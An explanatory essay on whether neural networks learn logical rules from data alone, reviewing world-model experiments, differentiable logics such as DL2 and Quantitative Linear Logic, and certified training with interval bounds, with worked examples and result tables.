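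Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on examples of this force, then used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on the distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that copies from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

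The study's experiments with the board game Othello show more directly what a network may learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed a legal next move. But when Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. A network that confuses two such boards can still always propose a legal move, so the original training did little to make it tell them apart.

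A reply appeared the following year. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training each bin was an unrelated symbol. The network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

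- They gave the network ordinary numbers instead of bins.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training.
- They let the network see only the last two positions, which is all that Newton's laws require when the time steps are short.

They could then read the force from the network's internal values with an R² of about 0.999. When they gave it 100 past positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network had then apparently fitted an ellipse to the observations, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

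The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because an ellipse drawn through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one with the poorer representation of the force.

This reply weakens the original conclusion without overturning it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, every planet orbits the same sun, so the network never has to learn how mass affects the force. They also looked for the force inside the network but did not test whether the network could use it for a new task, which was the original study's question. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that such readings cannot show which of several quantities a network uses. But the reply shows that the failure was not inevitable, since general design choices made a large difference. One of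 those choices, the short memory, came from people's background knowledge that the distant past does not matter in Newton's physics.

### What data alone does teach

The Neurify paper, which Flinkow and colleagues cited in 2023 to support their complaint about data, shows that many trained networks break reasonable rules. It does not vary the training data or examine why the networks broke them, so it can't show that data was the cause or that more data would not have helped. It also reports many successes, and its self-driving network had learned to keep its steering within 30 degrees for small image changes but not for large ones. On ten random images, Neurify proved that the network followed this rule when the contrast changed by 1%, and when the brightness changed by up to 10 units. With brightness changes of up to 100 units, it proved this for one image and found counterexamples for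 seven. When every pixel could change separately by up to 8 units, it found counterexamples for all ten.

The best figures for what networks learn without any help come from a paper that set out to help them. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built a system that turns logical rules into extra terms in the training loss. For comparison, they also trained networks on the data alone and measured how often these satisfied the rules:

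| Rule | Where it must hold | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Pairs of images from the data | 97.90% | 94.50% | 91.39% |
| Robustness | Every image near a given one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz | Pairs of images from the data | 9.65% | 5.62% | 5.00% |
| Lipschitz | Every pair of images near a given pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity | Images from the data | – | – | 93.67% |
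| Similarity | Every image near a given one | – | – | 50.47% |
| Segment | Every image on a line between two others | 17.58% | 21.24% | – |

Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. The robustness rule for pairs requires that two similar images get similar outputs, while the version for nearby images requires a high probability for the correct label. The Lipschitz rule limits the difference between two outputs to L times the difference between the images, where L is a fixed number. The similarity rule requires, for example, that a car gets a higher score for "truck" than for "dog". The segment rule requires that a blend of two images gets a similar blend of their outputs.

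The similarity figure of 93.67% is good evidence that a network can learn from data that cars are more like trucks than like dogs, without being given the rule explicitly. Cars and trucks share wheels, windows and roads, so a network that recognizes one will partly recognize the other. A network that learns to classify accurately therefore learns rules of this kind with almost no extra training. The robustness figures for pairs are less impressive than they look, because that rule applies only to images closer than a set distance. Any pair further apart satisfies it automatically, and two images picked at random are often very different.

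The Lipschitz rule failed for a reason that more of the same data would not fix. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the correct label's score rises further above the others. Training therefore tends to spread the scores out even after every answer is right, while the Lipschitz rule requires them to stay close together. The labels also don't include the value the engineer chose for L.

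A network can also satisfy a rule while giving the wrong answer. Fischer and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of pictures, with labels for only a fifth of the images. The rule required the network to give each group of related categories, such as people or trees, a total probability close to 0 or 1. The network classified 45.20% of the test images correctly but satisfied the rule on 74.80%.

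The largest drop in the table comes from extending a rule from the images in the data to all the images around them. Satisfaction of the similarity rule falls from 93.67% to 50.47%, although the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 91.69% and 91.89%. A gradient-based attack searched for the violations and may have missed some, so the true figure for nearby images may be lower. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues also used a verifier on networks trained only on data, and found 0% verified satisfaction for classification robustness on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The 2023 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues is less useful here because they deliberately cut the data and gave 10% of the images wrong labels.

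### The argument from scale

Nearly all of these networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, and defenders of more data can fairly ask what would happen if the networks were larger and better trained. Even small experiments show gains. One network in the Othello study was trained to judge which player had more tiles. It was right 75.4% of the time when trained from scratch and 95.6% of the time when it had first learned to predict moves from 20 million games. The shortcuts it had picked up were evidently useful for more than predicting legal moves.

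Better data can help as much as more data. At first, small errors in the predictions of Liu and colleagues' planet network built up from one step to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. This is a form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), and it needs no logical formula or verifier.

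Liu and colleagues also measured how the benefit grows with the amount of data. They trained small networks on simple waves, again divided into bins, and checked how well each network had learned the order of the bins. The shortfall from a perfect R² followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where D is the number of training positions and V is the number of bins. Doubling the data cuts the shortfall by about 55%, while doubling the number of bins makes it about 2.5 times as large. When they used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million training positions, more data still helped, but the gains slowed markedly. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more. These were toy problems, so the formula itself will not carry over to large networks, but the results suggest that scale can be an expensive substitute for a better design.

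Large language models offer the strongest case for scale, since they learn from a large share of what people have written, including the rules. Vafa and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not explain that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models. The missing forces could be calculated from the data provided. The paper's sample prompt gives each position as coordinates x and y, with the sun at the origin, and shows two of the known forces. Multiplying either force by x² + y², the squared distance, gives about 0.0212, so dividing 0.0212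 by x² + y² would have given the missing forces.

That test was small, and the models have improved greatly since then, so the failures in 2025 don't establish a limit on what networks can learn from data.

But a model that knows a rule may not follow it on every input. A language model can explain that no traffic light is red and green at once, yet it could still label some picture as both. Its score on a physics test, like a classifier's accuracy, is an average over a set of examples, whereas a property of the form "for every x" is false if a single x breaks it. The MNIST network from the first section classified nearly every digit correctly and still broke its rule almost every time under attack.

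Statistics can narrow this gap but not close it. If a network passes every one of n independent random tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 1.5 million tests, the number of simulated encounters in the earlier certification work for ACAS Xu, that bound is about two in a million. The bound holds only if the tests are drawn from the same distribution as real inputs. It is no use against an attacker who searches for failures, and little use if people change how they use the system.

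For many purposes, a low failure rate is enough. Most possible pixel patterns are noise that no camera will record, and Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour from a network on inputs it will never encounter. A photo app that mislabels one picture in a million works very well, and more data is probably the cheapest way to improve it. The argument is much weaker for a collision-avoidance system, where one failure can kill hundreds of people and the dangerous inputs can occur in practice.

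Engineers can also search for inputs on which the current network breaks the rule, add these to the training set with corrected outputs, and train again. When the rule is robustness, this is called adversarial training. On the tent with the movable bend, the search would soon find x = 0.9, and an example there would rule out that particular network. However, engineers need a precise statement of the rule to recognize failures. Once they have written it, they can also put it directly into the training loss.

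## The case for adding logical requirements to the training loss

Engineers can use the same logical formula during and after training. During training, it is turned into a penalty that grows as the network breaks the rule more badly. Afterwards, a verifier checks whether the network satisfies it. Fischer and colleagues built DL2 around the penalty. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Thomas Flinkow, Rosemary Monahan and others have since argued that the penalty and the proof should come from the same formula.

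One reason to add logical requirements to the training loss is that ordinary training often produces networks for which the proof fails. Another is that a penalty written by hand can easily enforce a slightly different property from the intended one. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a classifier to keep the right label on altered images, but doesn't ensure that its outputs stay close to their original values. Affeldt and colleagues describe Vehicle, a programming language that addresses this mismatch. The engineer states the property once, and Vehicle translates it into both a question for a verifier and a term for the training loss. The second translation needs a differentiable logic, a set of rules for turning formulas into numbers that gradient descent can reduce.

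### The penalty on the tent network

The combined loss is

loss on the data + λ · penalty for breaking the rule

where the balance parameter λ sets how much the rule counts against the data. For the pressure limit y ≤ 0.5, DL2's penalty is max(y − 0.5, 0), which is zero when the limit holds and equals the excess when it doesn't.

With a = 2 and b = −4, the tent network's output is 0 at both training examples, so the penalty is zero there and adding it to the loss would change nothing. At x = 0.5 the output is 1 and the penalty is 0.5. Training therefore has to evaluate the penalty at x = 0.5, which is not in the data.

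Suppose it does, with λ = 1 and a step size of 1. The data loss and its slope are both zero, so only the penalty affects the first step. The output at x = 0.5 is a/2, so the penalty's slope is 0.5 with respect to a and zero with respect to b. The step lowers a from 2 to 1.5 and leaves b at −4. This lowers the peak to 0.75 but also changes the output at x = 1 from 0, the correct value, to −0.5. In later steps, the data loss corrects the fit while the penalty keeps lowering the peak. If the steps are small, the weights end up very close to a = 1 and b = −2, which fit both examples and stay within the limit.

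Any positive λ leads there eventually, because the two aims are compatible. They conflict if the training data also includes a mislabelled third example that gives 1 as the correct output at x = 0.5. Fitting that example would break the limit, so the outcome depends on λ. The combined loss is lowest when the peak is the larger of 1 − 1.5λ and 0.5. With λ = 0.2 the peak is 0.7, and the limit holds only if λ is at least 1/3. For a practical network, nobody knows this threshold in advance.

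### The search for the worst input

In general, training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average, over the training examples x̂, of

loss at x̂ + λ · (largest penalty at any x in B)

where B is the set of inputs that the rule covers. For robustness, B is a small box around x̂, and for the pressure limit it is the whole range from 0 to 1. Finding the largest penalty exactly would take too long, so most systems approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at some input, moves it a few times in the direction that raises the penalty, and puts it back at the edge of B whenever it leaves. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty at the input it found.

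On the original tent, a search that starts at x = 0.3 finds a penalty of 0.1 and a slope of 2, and soon climbs to the peak. A search that starts at x = 0.1 fails because the output there is 0.2, where the penalty is zero and has no slope to follow. Fischer and colleagues instead search with the penalty for the opposite formula, y > 0.5. Its slope at x = 0.1 leads the search toward a violation, but the penalty reaches zero just past x = 0.25, so the search finds a violation but not the worst one. Another remedy is to start from many random points.

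The search makes training much slower. In the DL2 experiments, rules about the training images alone roughly doubled the training time, while rules that needed a search multiplied it by about ten.

### DL2's rules and results

DL2 builds the penalty for a long formula out of the penalties for its parts:

- For t ≤ t′, the penalty is max(t − t′, 0).
- For "A and B", it is the sum of the two penalties.
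- For "A or B", it is their product.
- "A implies B" becomes "not A, or B".
- "Not" has no formula of its own. DL2 moves it inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not t ≤ t′" becomes t′ < t. A strict comparison adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal.

Penalties are never negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if either part is. The whole penalty is therefore zero exactly when the formula is true.

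Property 2 of ACAS Xu is an "or" requirement, since "clear of conflict" must score lower than at least one other action. If "clear of conflict" scores 5 and the others score 4, 3, 2 and 1, the penalty is the product of the differences, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Raising the score of 4 to 4.5 halves the penalty to 12.

In Fischer and colleagues' experiments, DL2 raised satisfaction of the car-and-truck similarity rule on nearby images from 50.47% to 99.42%. Satisfaction of the robustness rule on nearby images rose from 0% to above 99.9% on all three data sets. The segment rule was harder to satisfy, and its rate on MNIST rose only from 17.58% to 42.19%. All the figures for nearby images come from testing with attacks. Accuracy usually fell by less than five percentage points, but training with the Lipschitz rule for nearby images cut accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 92.79% to 81.10%.

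Two smaller experiments are better evidence that a rule can supply knowledge missing from the labels. In one, a network had to predict the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a random graph. It was trained only on rules that any set of shortest distances obeys, without any correct answers. For example, the starting point is at distance zero, and the distances of neighbouring points differ by at most one step. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the answers and 0.668 for always guessing 1. In the other experiment, the training of the CIFAR-100 network applied the rule about groups of categories to unlabelled images. The network's accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%, and the rate at which it satisfied the rule rose from 74.80% to 90.85%.

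### Other ways to combine conditions

Fuzzy logics are much older than DL2. They give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the penalty is 1 minus the truth of the whole formula. In the table, x and y are the values of two statements:

| Logic | x and y | x or y | x implies y |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | x + y | x·y | "not x, or y" |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y |
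| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(x + y, 1) | min(1 − x + y, 1) |
| Product | x·y | x + y − x·y | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | (1/p)·log(eᵖˣ + eᵖʸ) | −(1/p)·log(e⁻ᵖˣ + e⁻ᵖʸ) | y − x |

A fourth fuzzy logic, Yager's, has an adjustable parameter. It equals Łukasiewicz logic at one setting and approaches Gödel's as the parameter grows.

Fuzzy logics normally have no rule for comparing two numbers, so in 2023 Flinkow and colleagues adapted one from earlier work. To find how true t ≤ t′ is, the rule divides any excess of t over t′ by |t| + |t′| + 0.05 and subtracts the result from 1. By this rule, the limit is about 0.68 true at the tent's peak. The rule measures violations in relative terms, so 21 ≤ 20 is about as false as 21,000 ≤ 20,000, whereas DL2's penalties for the two are 1 and 1,000.

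Gödel's "and" takes the minimum of its conditions' truth values, which suits gradient descent badly. If one condition is 0.1 true and another is 0.2 true, the result is 0.1, and it stays 0.1 even if the second becomes fully true. The slope for the second condition is zero, so it has no effect on training until the first reaches 0.2. With the 243 traffic rules from the previous section, each image would train the network on only the rule its output broke worst.

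Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) called this the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. They were designing rewards for robots that learn tasks described in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements that unfold over time. An "and" is shadow-lifting if improving any one condition improves the total. Their definition requires this only where all the conditions have the same value, while the 2026 paper on Quantitative Linear Logic extends the requirement to all finite values.

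The product is shadow-lifting, but its slopes are tiny when both conditions are nearly false. Łukasiewicz logic is worse because its slopes can be exactly zero. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two values that should both be 1 and start at 0.2. Their "and" is max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and small changes leave it at 0, so training cannot begin. DL2's penalty is 0.8 + 0.8, and it falls as soon as either value rises. Łukasiewicz's "or" can also give a penalty of zero when two comparisons both fail. If each is 0.5 true, their "or" is 1, so training stops without fixing either one.

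### Three properties that cannot coexist

People who work with logic usually want two other properties from an "and". It should be idempotent, so that "A and A" has the same value as "A". Otherwise, writing a rule twice gives it extra weight in training, as happens in DL2. It should also be associative, so that a compiler can move the brackets in a long formula without changing the loss.

Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. Suppose three conditions have values 1, 1 and 1.1, where higher is better. By associativity we can combine the two 1s first, and by idempotence they become a single 1, which leaves "1 and 1.1". If the middle value rises to 1.1, we can combine the two 1.1s in the same way, which again leaves "1 and 1.1". One condition has improved but the total has not, so the "and" is not shadow-lifting.

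Every logic therefore lacks at least one of the three:

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's STL logic | yes | no | yes |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | almost | yes | yes |

In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) checked the first six rows with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They also filled gaps in the published proofs of shadow-lifting.

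### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow and colleagues published Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) in May 2026. Its values run from −∞ to +∞, and lower means truer, just as a lower loss is better. "Not x" is −x, and the comparison y ≤ 0.5 becomes y − 0.5. The name comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats statements as resources that can't be freely copied, and it has two kinds of "and". In QLL, one is addition and the other, which training uses, is the formula in the first table.

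That formula is a smooth version of the maximum, which is the strict "and" when lower values mean truer. Suppose two conditions exceed their limits by 0.5 and 0.2. The maximum is 0.5, with a slope of 1 for the first condition and 0 for the second. With p = 5, QLL gives 0.54, with slopes of about 0.82 and 0.18, so most of the correction goes to the worse violation and some goes to the other. DL2 gives 0.7, with a slope of 1 for both. As p grows, QLL approaches the maximum.

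In QLL, "A and A" exceeds "A" by exactly (log 2)/p, so idempotence fails by an amount that shrinks as p grows. The smooth "or" gives values that are too low. If two conditions each exceed their limits by 0.1, their "or" with p = 5 is about −0.04, which would count as true even though both conditions fail. The guarantee that a formula is true when its value is zero or less holds only in the limit of infinite p.

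QLL's penalty keeps its slope even when a rule holds. From x = 0.1 on the tent, y − 0.5 rises all the way to the peak, so the search that failed with DL2 now works. Flinkow and colleagues suspect this is one reason networks trained with QLL passed proofs more often than those trained with DL2. The drawback is that training keeps lowering y after the limit holds. The tent has no example in the middle to keep the peak up, so this penalty would eventually lower the whole graph to zero, which is safe but more than the engineer asked for.

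### The 2023 comparison

In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics on three image sets. They made the training data poor so that the rules would have room to help. They used 10% of the training images from Fashion-MNIST, 50% from CIFAR-10 and 90% from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. They applied the rules only to the training images and did not search for worse inputs nearby.

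For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Flinkow and colleagues used similarity rules because these contain "implies". In the DL2 paper, the rule about cars applied when the correct label was "car". That condition is either true or false, and all fuzzy versions of "implies" agree in those two cases. Flinkow and colleagues therefore made the condition a matter of degree. In their version, if the network gives "car" a probability of at least 1/10, "truck" must score at least as high as "dog".

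For each combination of logic and data set, they tried 15 values of λ from 0 to 10 and kept the one with the best combined result. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of correct labels, and "rule" is the share of test images on which the network satisfied the rule, both in per cent:

| "x implies y" | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
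| Data only | 77.55 | 84.31 | 79.06 | 48.65 |
| DL2 | 77.88 | 89.15 | 78.55 | 52.21 |
| Gödel | 63.46 | 91.30 | 77.65 | 81.56 |
| Kleene-Dienes: max(1 − x, y) | 75.39 | 80.59 | 78.82 | 72.94 |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.64 | 97.28 | 76.06 | 87.75 |
| Goguen: 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x | 67.25 | 95.54 | 74.83 | 88.67 |
| Reichenbach: 1 − x + x·y | 76.79 | 92.56 | 79.14 | 80.51 |
| Reichenbach, reshaped by an S-curve | 77.06 | 93.63 | 78.30 | 80.87 |
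| Reichenbach with squares: √(1 − x² + x²y²) | 76.88 | 95.94 | 78.31 | 90.74 |
| Yager: yˣ | 74.14 | 80.15 | 77.81 | 73.19 |

The squared Reichenbach version did best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised satisfaction of the rule from 48.65% to 90.74% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Flinkow and colleagues write that the logics always improved rule satisfaction and always reduced accuracy slightly, but the table has two exceptions to each claim. Gödel's "implies" lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 14 points, which is a large drop.

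For the traffic signs, Flinkow and colleagues reused the group rule from CIFAR-100, which requires each group's total probability to be close to 0 or 1. The groups here were categories such as speed limits. The rule tested how each logic handles "and", because it joins one condition for each group. A network trained on data alone satisfied the rule on 49.97% of images, with 89.93% accuracy. DL2 reached 77.25% with 88.16% accuracy, and Gödel's minimum, which lacks shadow-lifting, reached 74.20% with 88.38%. Shadow-lifting therefore made little difference here, despite the strong theoretical case for it.

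The large gains on CIFAR-10 are convincing, but the results don't establish a ranking of the logics. DL2 scored 52.21% and Kleene-Dienes scored 72.94%, even though both rewrite "implies" as "not x, or y". Flinkow and colleagues think the most likely reason is a poor choice of λ, and they report no margins of error. The rules rarely improved accuracy, even though the data were scarce and partly wrong. This suggests that these particular rules contained little that would help a network recognize the objects.

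### From small boxes to any box

A longer follow-up, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, 2024), added the search for the worst input near each training image. The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues extends the search to any box, meaning a separate lower and upper limit for each input. This covers properties like those of ACAS Xu. An "or" in P joins boxes, and an "and" takes their overlap.

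On MNIST, DL2 raised the rate at which the network satisfied the first section's robustness rule when tested with attacks from 0.49% to 92.38%. Its accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. Fuzzy logic did almost as well on the rule, at 92.18%, but its accuracy fell to 86.27%.

The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Flinkow and colleagues used a glider drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should descend along the straight line y = −x. A small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons receives two velocities, the pitch angle, its rate of change and the position. It outputs the position of the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. The four rules were:

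1. Far above the line, pitch down (output at least 0.187).
2. Close to the line and at a suitable pitch angle, keep the output between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up (output at most 0.187).
4. Close to the line, change the output by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

They trained separate networks for each rule, with these results under attack:

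| Rule | Data only | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | Growth in prediction error (DL2, fuzzy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 1.8×, 1.9× |
| 2 | 0% | 95.31% | 85.94% | 2.9×, 3.1× |
| 3 | 0% | 95.31% | 92.19% | 3.4×, 3.2× |
| 4 | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% | 5.1×, 6.0× |

The network trained on data alone had a typical error of about 3% of the output range. For rule 4, the error grew to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy logic. The study doesn't report whether the drones still flew well with errors of this size.

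The differences between the logics are also less certain than they look. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests there were only 64 test cases. For rule 2, Yager logic scored 85.94% and the other three fuzzy logics scored 82.81%. But an output cannot be both too low and too high, so one half of the rule is always completely true, and every fuzzy "and" then returns the value of the other half. The four logics should therefore have trained identically, so the gap of two cases must come from numerical details or chance.

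The boxes may account for some of the lost accuracy. The height of the line depends on the drone's horizontal position, but a box needs fixed limits. Flinkow and colleagues therefore calculated the limit from the horizontal position in the training example and let the actual position vary. For an example at x = 10, the box for "far above the line" contains every height from −8 upwards. Rule 1 therefore requires a drone at x = 1 and y = −7 to pitch down, even though it is 6 metres below the line. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that boxes are imprecise and mention more flexible shapes, which would take much more computing. The definition of "moving fast" in rule 3 seems to contain a misprint, since it requires a forward velocity below −0.3 when the listed range is 0.97 to 3.49.

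### Objections and replies

Flinkow and colleagues' 2023 search over λ took more than 300 full training runs, which they call infeasible for practical use. Shorter runs did not reliably predict the best value, and the results rose and fell unpredictably as λ changed. With a bad λ, the worst logic could even outperform the theoretically best one.

Later work largely removes this problem. The 2025 framework uses GradNorm, an existing method that rebalances the two losses automatically during training. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues set λ to half the ratio of the data loss's gradient size to the penalty's gradient size, so the rule always has half as much influence on the weights as the data, whichever logic supplies the penalty. The half is still a choice, and a safety engineer might reasonably want more. But it is a single number with a clear meaning, and Flinkow and colleagues used it in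 every experiment without tuning it for each logic.

Another objection is that the rule is no longer available once training ends. The finished network contains only weights, so it cannot use the formula to check an answer or to report its confidence. Ordinary software can still check a rule like the pressure limit by comparing each output with 0.5, and intervene if the output breaks the rule. This doesn't work for robustness, because that rule covers all the inputs near the current one, and a single output cannot show whether it holds.

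The most serious objection is that a low penalty does not guarantee that the network obeys the rule. PGD may miss the worst input, and a network that obeys the rule around every training example may still break it elsewhere. Flinkow and colleagues accept this and reply that the penalty is meant to produce a network worth verifying, and that the proof comes later. That is a good answer if the proof succeeds. If it fails, the engineer has to train again with the same PGD search that already missed something. One alternative is to replace the search with guaranteed bounds on the penalty, which verifiers can compute during training.

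## The case for using a verifier during training

A verifier, unlike an attack, bounds a network's behavior on every input in a region at once. These bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them like any other loss. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham et al., 2018) was an early attempt at this, in which a second network learned to bound how badly the first could violate the property. Current methods, known as certified training, calculate the bounds directly. Another approach runs a verifier between rounds of training and adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data.

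### Interval bounds as a loss

Most certified training uses interval bound propagation. Suppose a neuron computes 2u − 3v + 1, with u between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. At the middle of both ranges the result is 1.4. Each input can move 0.1 from its middle, and at worst both moves push the result the same way, so it can change by 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. It therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.9. For a whole layer with weights W and constants c, the rule is

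new middle = W · old middle + c

new half-width = |W| · old half-width

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the limits of its output.

Training computes the loss from the worst last-layer scores that the limits allow, using the lower limit for the correct label and the upper limit for every other label. If the correct label still has the highest score, the network provably predicts it for every input in the region. This loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, so reducing it lowers a guaranteed upper limit on that worst case.

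The tent network shows what this costs. Fitting its two examples requires b = −2a, so

y = a·ReLU(x) − 2a·ReLU(x − 0.5)

For x from 0 to 1 and a positive a, the first term is at most a and the second is at most 0, so the computed upper limit is a. But the first term reaches a only at x = 1, where the second is −a, so the true maximum is only a/2, at x = 0.5. Interval training therefore keeps a at or below 0.5 to satisfy the pressure limit y ≤ 0.5, although a ≤ 1 would be enough.

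Suppose the data also includes a third, correct example with output 0.5 at x = 0.5. The network with a = 1 fits all three examples and stays within the limit, but its computed upper bound is 1, so interval training rules it out. The largest value of a that interval training allows is 0.5, which gives an output of 0.25 at x = 0.5, half the correct value. Loose bounds also make image classifiers less accurate by ruling out many networks that are both accurate and safe.

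The looseness depends on the weights as well as on the function they produce. Between 0 and 1, this formula gives exactly the same tent:

y = a/2 − a·ReLU(x − 0.5) − a·ReLU(0.5 − x)

Neither ReLU's output can be negative, so the computed upper limit is now a/2, the true maximum. A large network can produce the same function in many ways, and interval training favours those with tight bounds.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

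An attack gives a penalty that may be too low, and bounds give one that may be too high. On the original tent, with a = 2, the worst penalty for breaking the pressure limit is 0.5. An attack that stops at x = 0.3 reports 0.1, while interval bounds report 1.5. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes a family of losses that can take any position between the two. The simplest, MTL-IBP, is

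(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · loss from the bounds

where α is a number from 0 to 1. CC-IBP averages the network's outputs in the same proportions before calculating the loss. SABR computes interval bounds only over a small box around the input that the attack found.

Suppose the attack finds the tent's peak. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP trains on 0.9 × a/2 + 0.1 × a = 0.55a. SABR gets the same value from a box one tenth the width of the full range, from x = 0.45 to 0.55. Both methods allow any a up to about 0.91, so the network can almost fit the third example.

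A low loss is no longer a proof, because the mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A stronger verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, has to provide the proof after training. The mixture still has to include enough of the bound loss for that proof to succeed.

In practice, a very small share, α, is enough. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Lowering α raised ordinary accuracy. It also raised the percentage of images with a proof at first, but that percentage fell sharply once α dropped below a certain point.

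The AD-CERT method trains a network with the help of a teacher, a network of the same design already trained on attacked images. One loss term trains the new network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original image, and a second term reduces the interval bounds. With ordinary labels, widening the gap between the correct score and the others always lowers the loss, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for that gap. De Palma's CC-Dist also uses a teacher, but trains the new network to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer.

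### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with tighter bounds can give worse results, although it would seem an obvious way to avoid losing accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bounds. They could prove robustness for 86.8% of images when they trained with intervals, the loosest kind, compared with 83.7% for the slightly tighter hBox and only 70.2% for the much tighter linear bounds of CROWN.

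Jovanović and colleagues proved that if training always found the best possible weights, a strictly tighter method could never do worse. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals but still did worse, so gradient descent must have found poorer weights, and the bounds themselves are not at fault.

They suggest two causes. The first is that some tight bounds can jump when the weights change only slightly. When a ReLU's input z can be negative or positive, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with either the line 0 or the line z, depending on which end of the range is further from zero. Suppose the output is −ReLU(z), which is never above 0. If z runs from −1.01 to 1, CROWN uses the line 0 and computes an upper limit of 0. If a tiny change in the weights makes the range −0.99 to 1, CROWN switches to the line z, and the upper limit jumps to 0.99. This jump can't be predicted from the slope just before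 it.

The other cause is sensitivity. Some bounds change smoothly but depend on the weights in such a complicated way that the slope poorly predicts the effect of even a small step. Interval bounds have neither problem.

If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should make tight bounds more useful. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that it does. With smoothing, training on tight bounds beat the best earlier methods in many settings on the same network design. Loose bounds therefore seem to work better because they are easier to train with, and the leading methods of 2026 still use them.

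### Results on CIFAR-10

The usual test is robustness on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 2/255 or 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to two or eight brightness steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the region. Melis and colleagues compared these results, all in per cent:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
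|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
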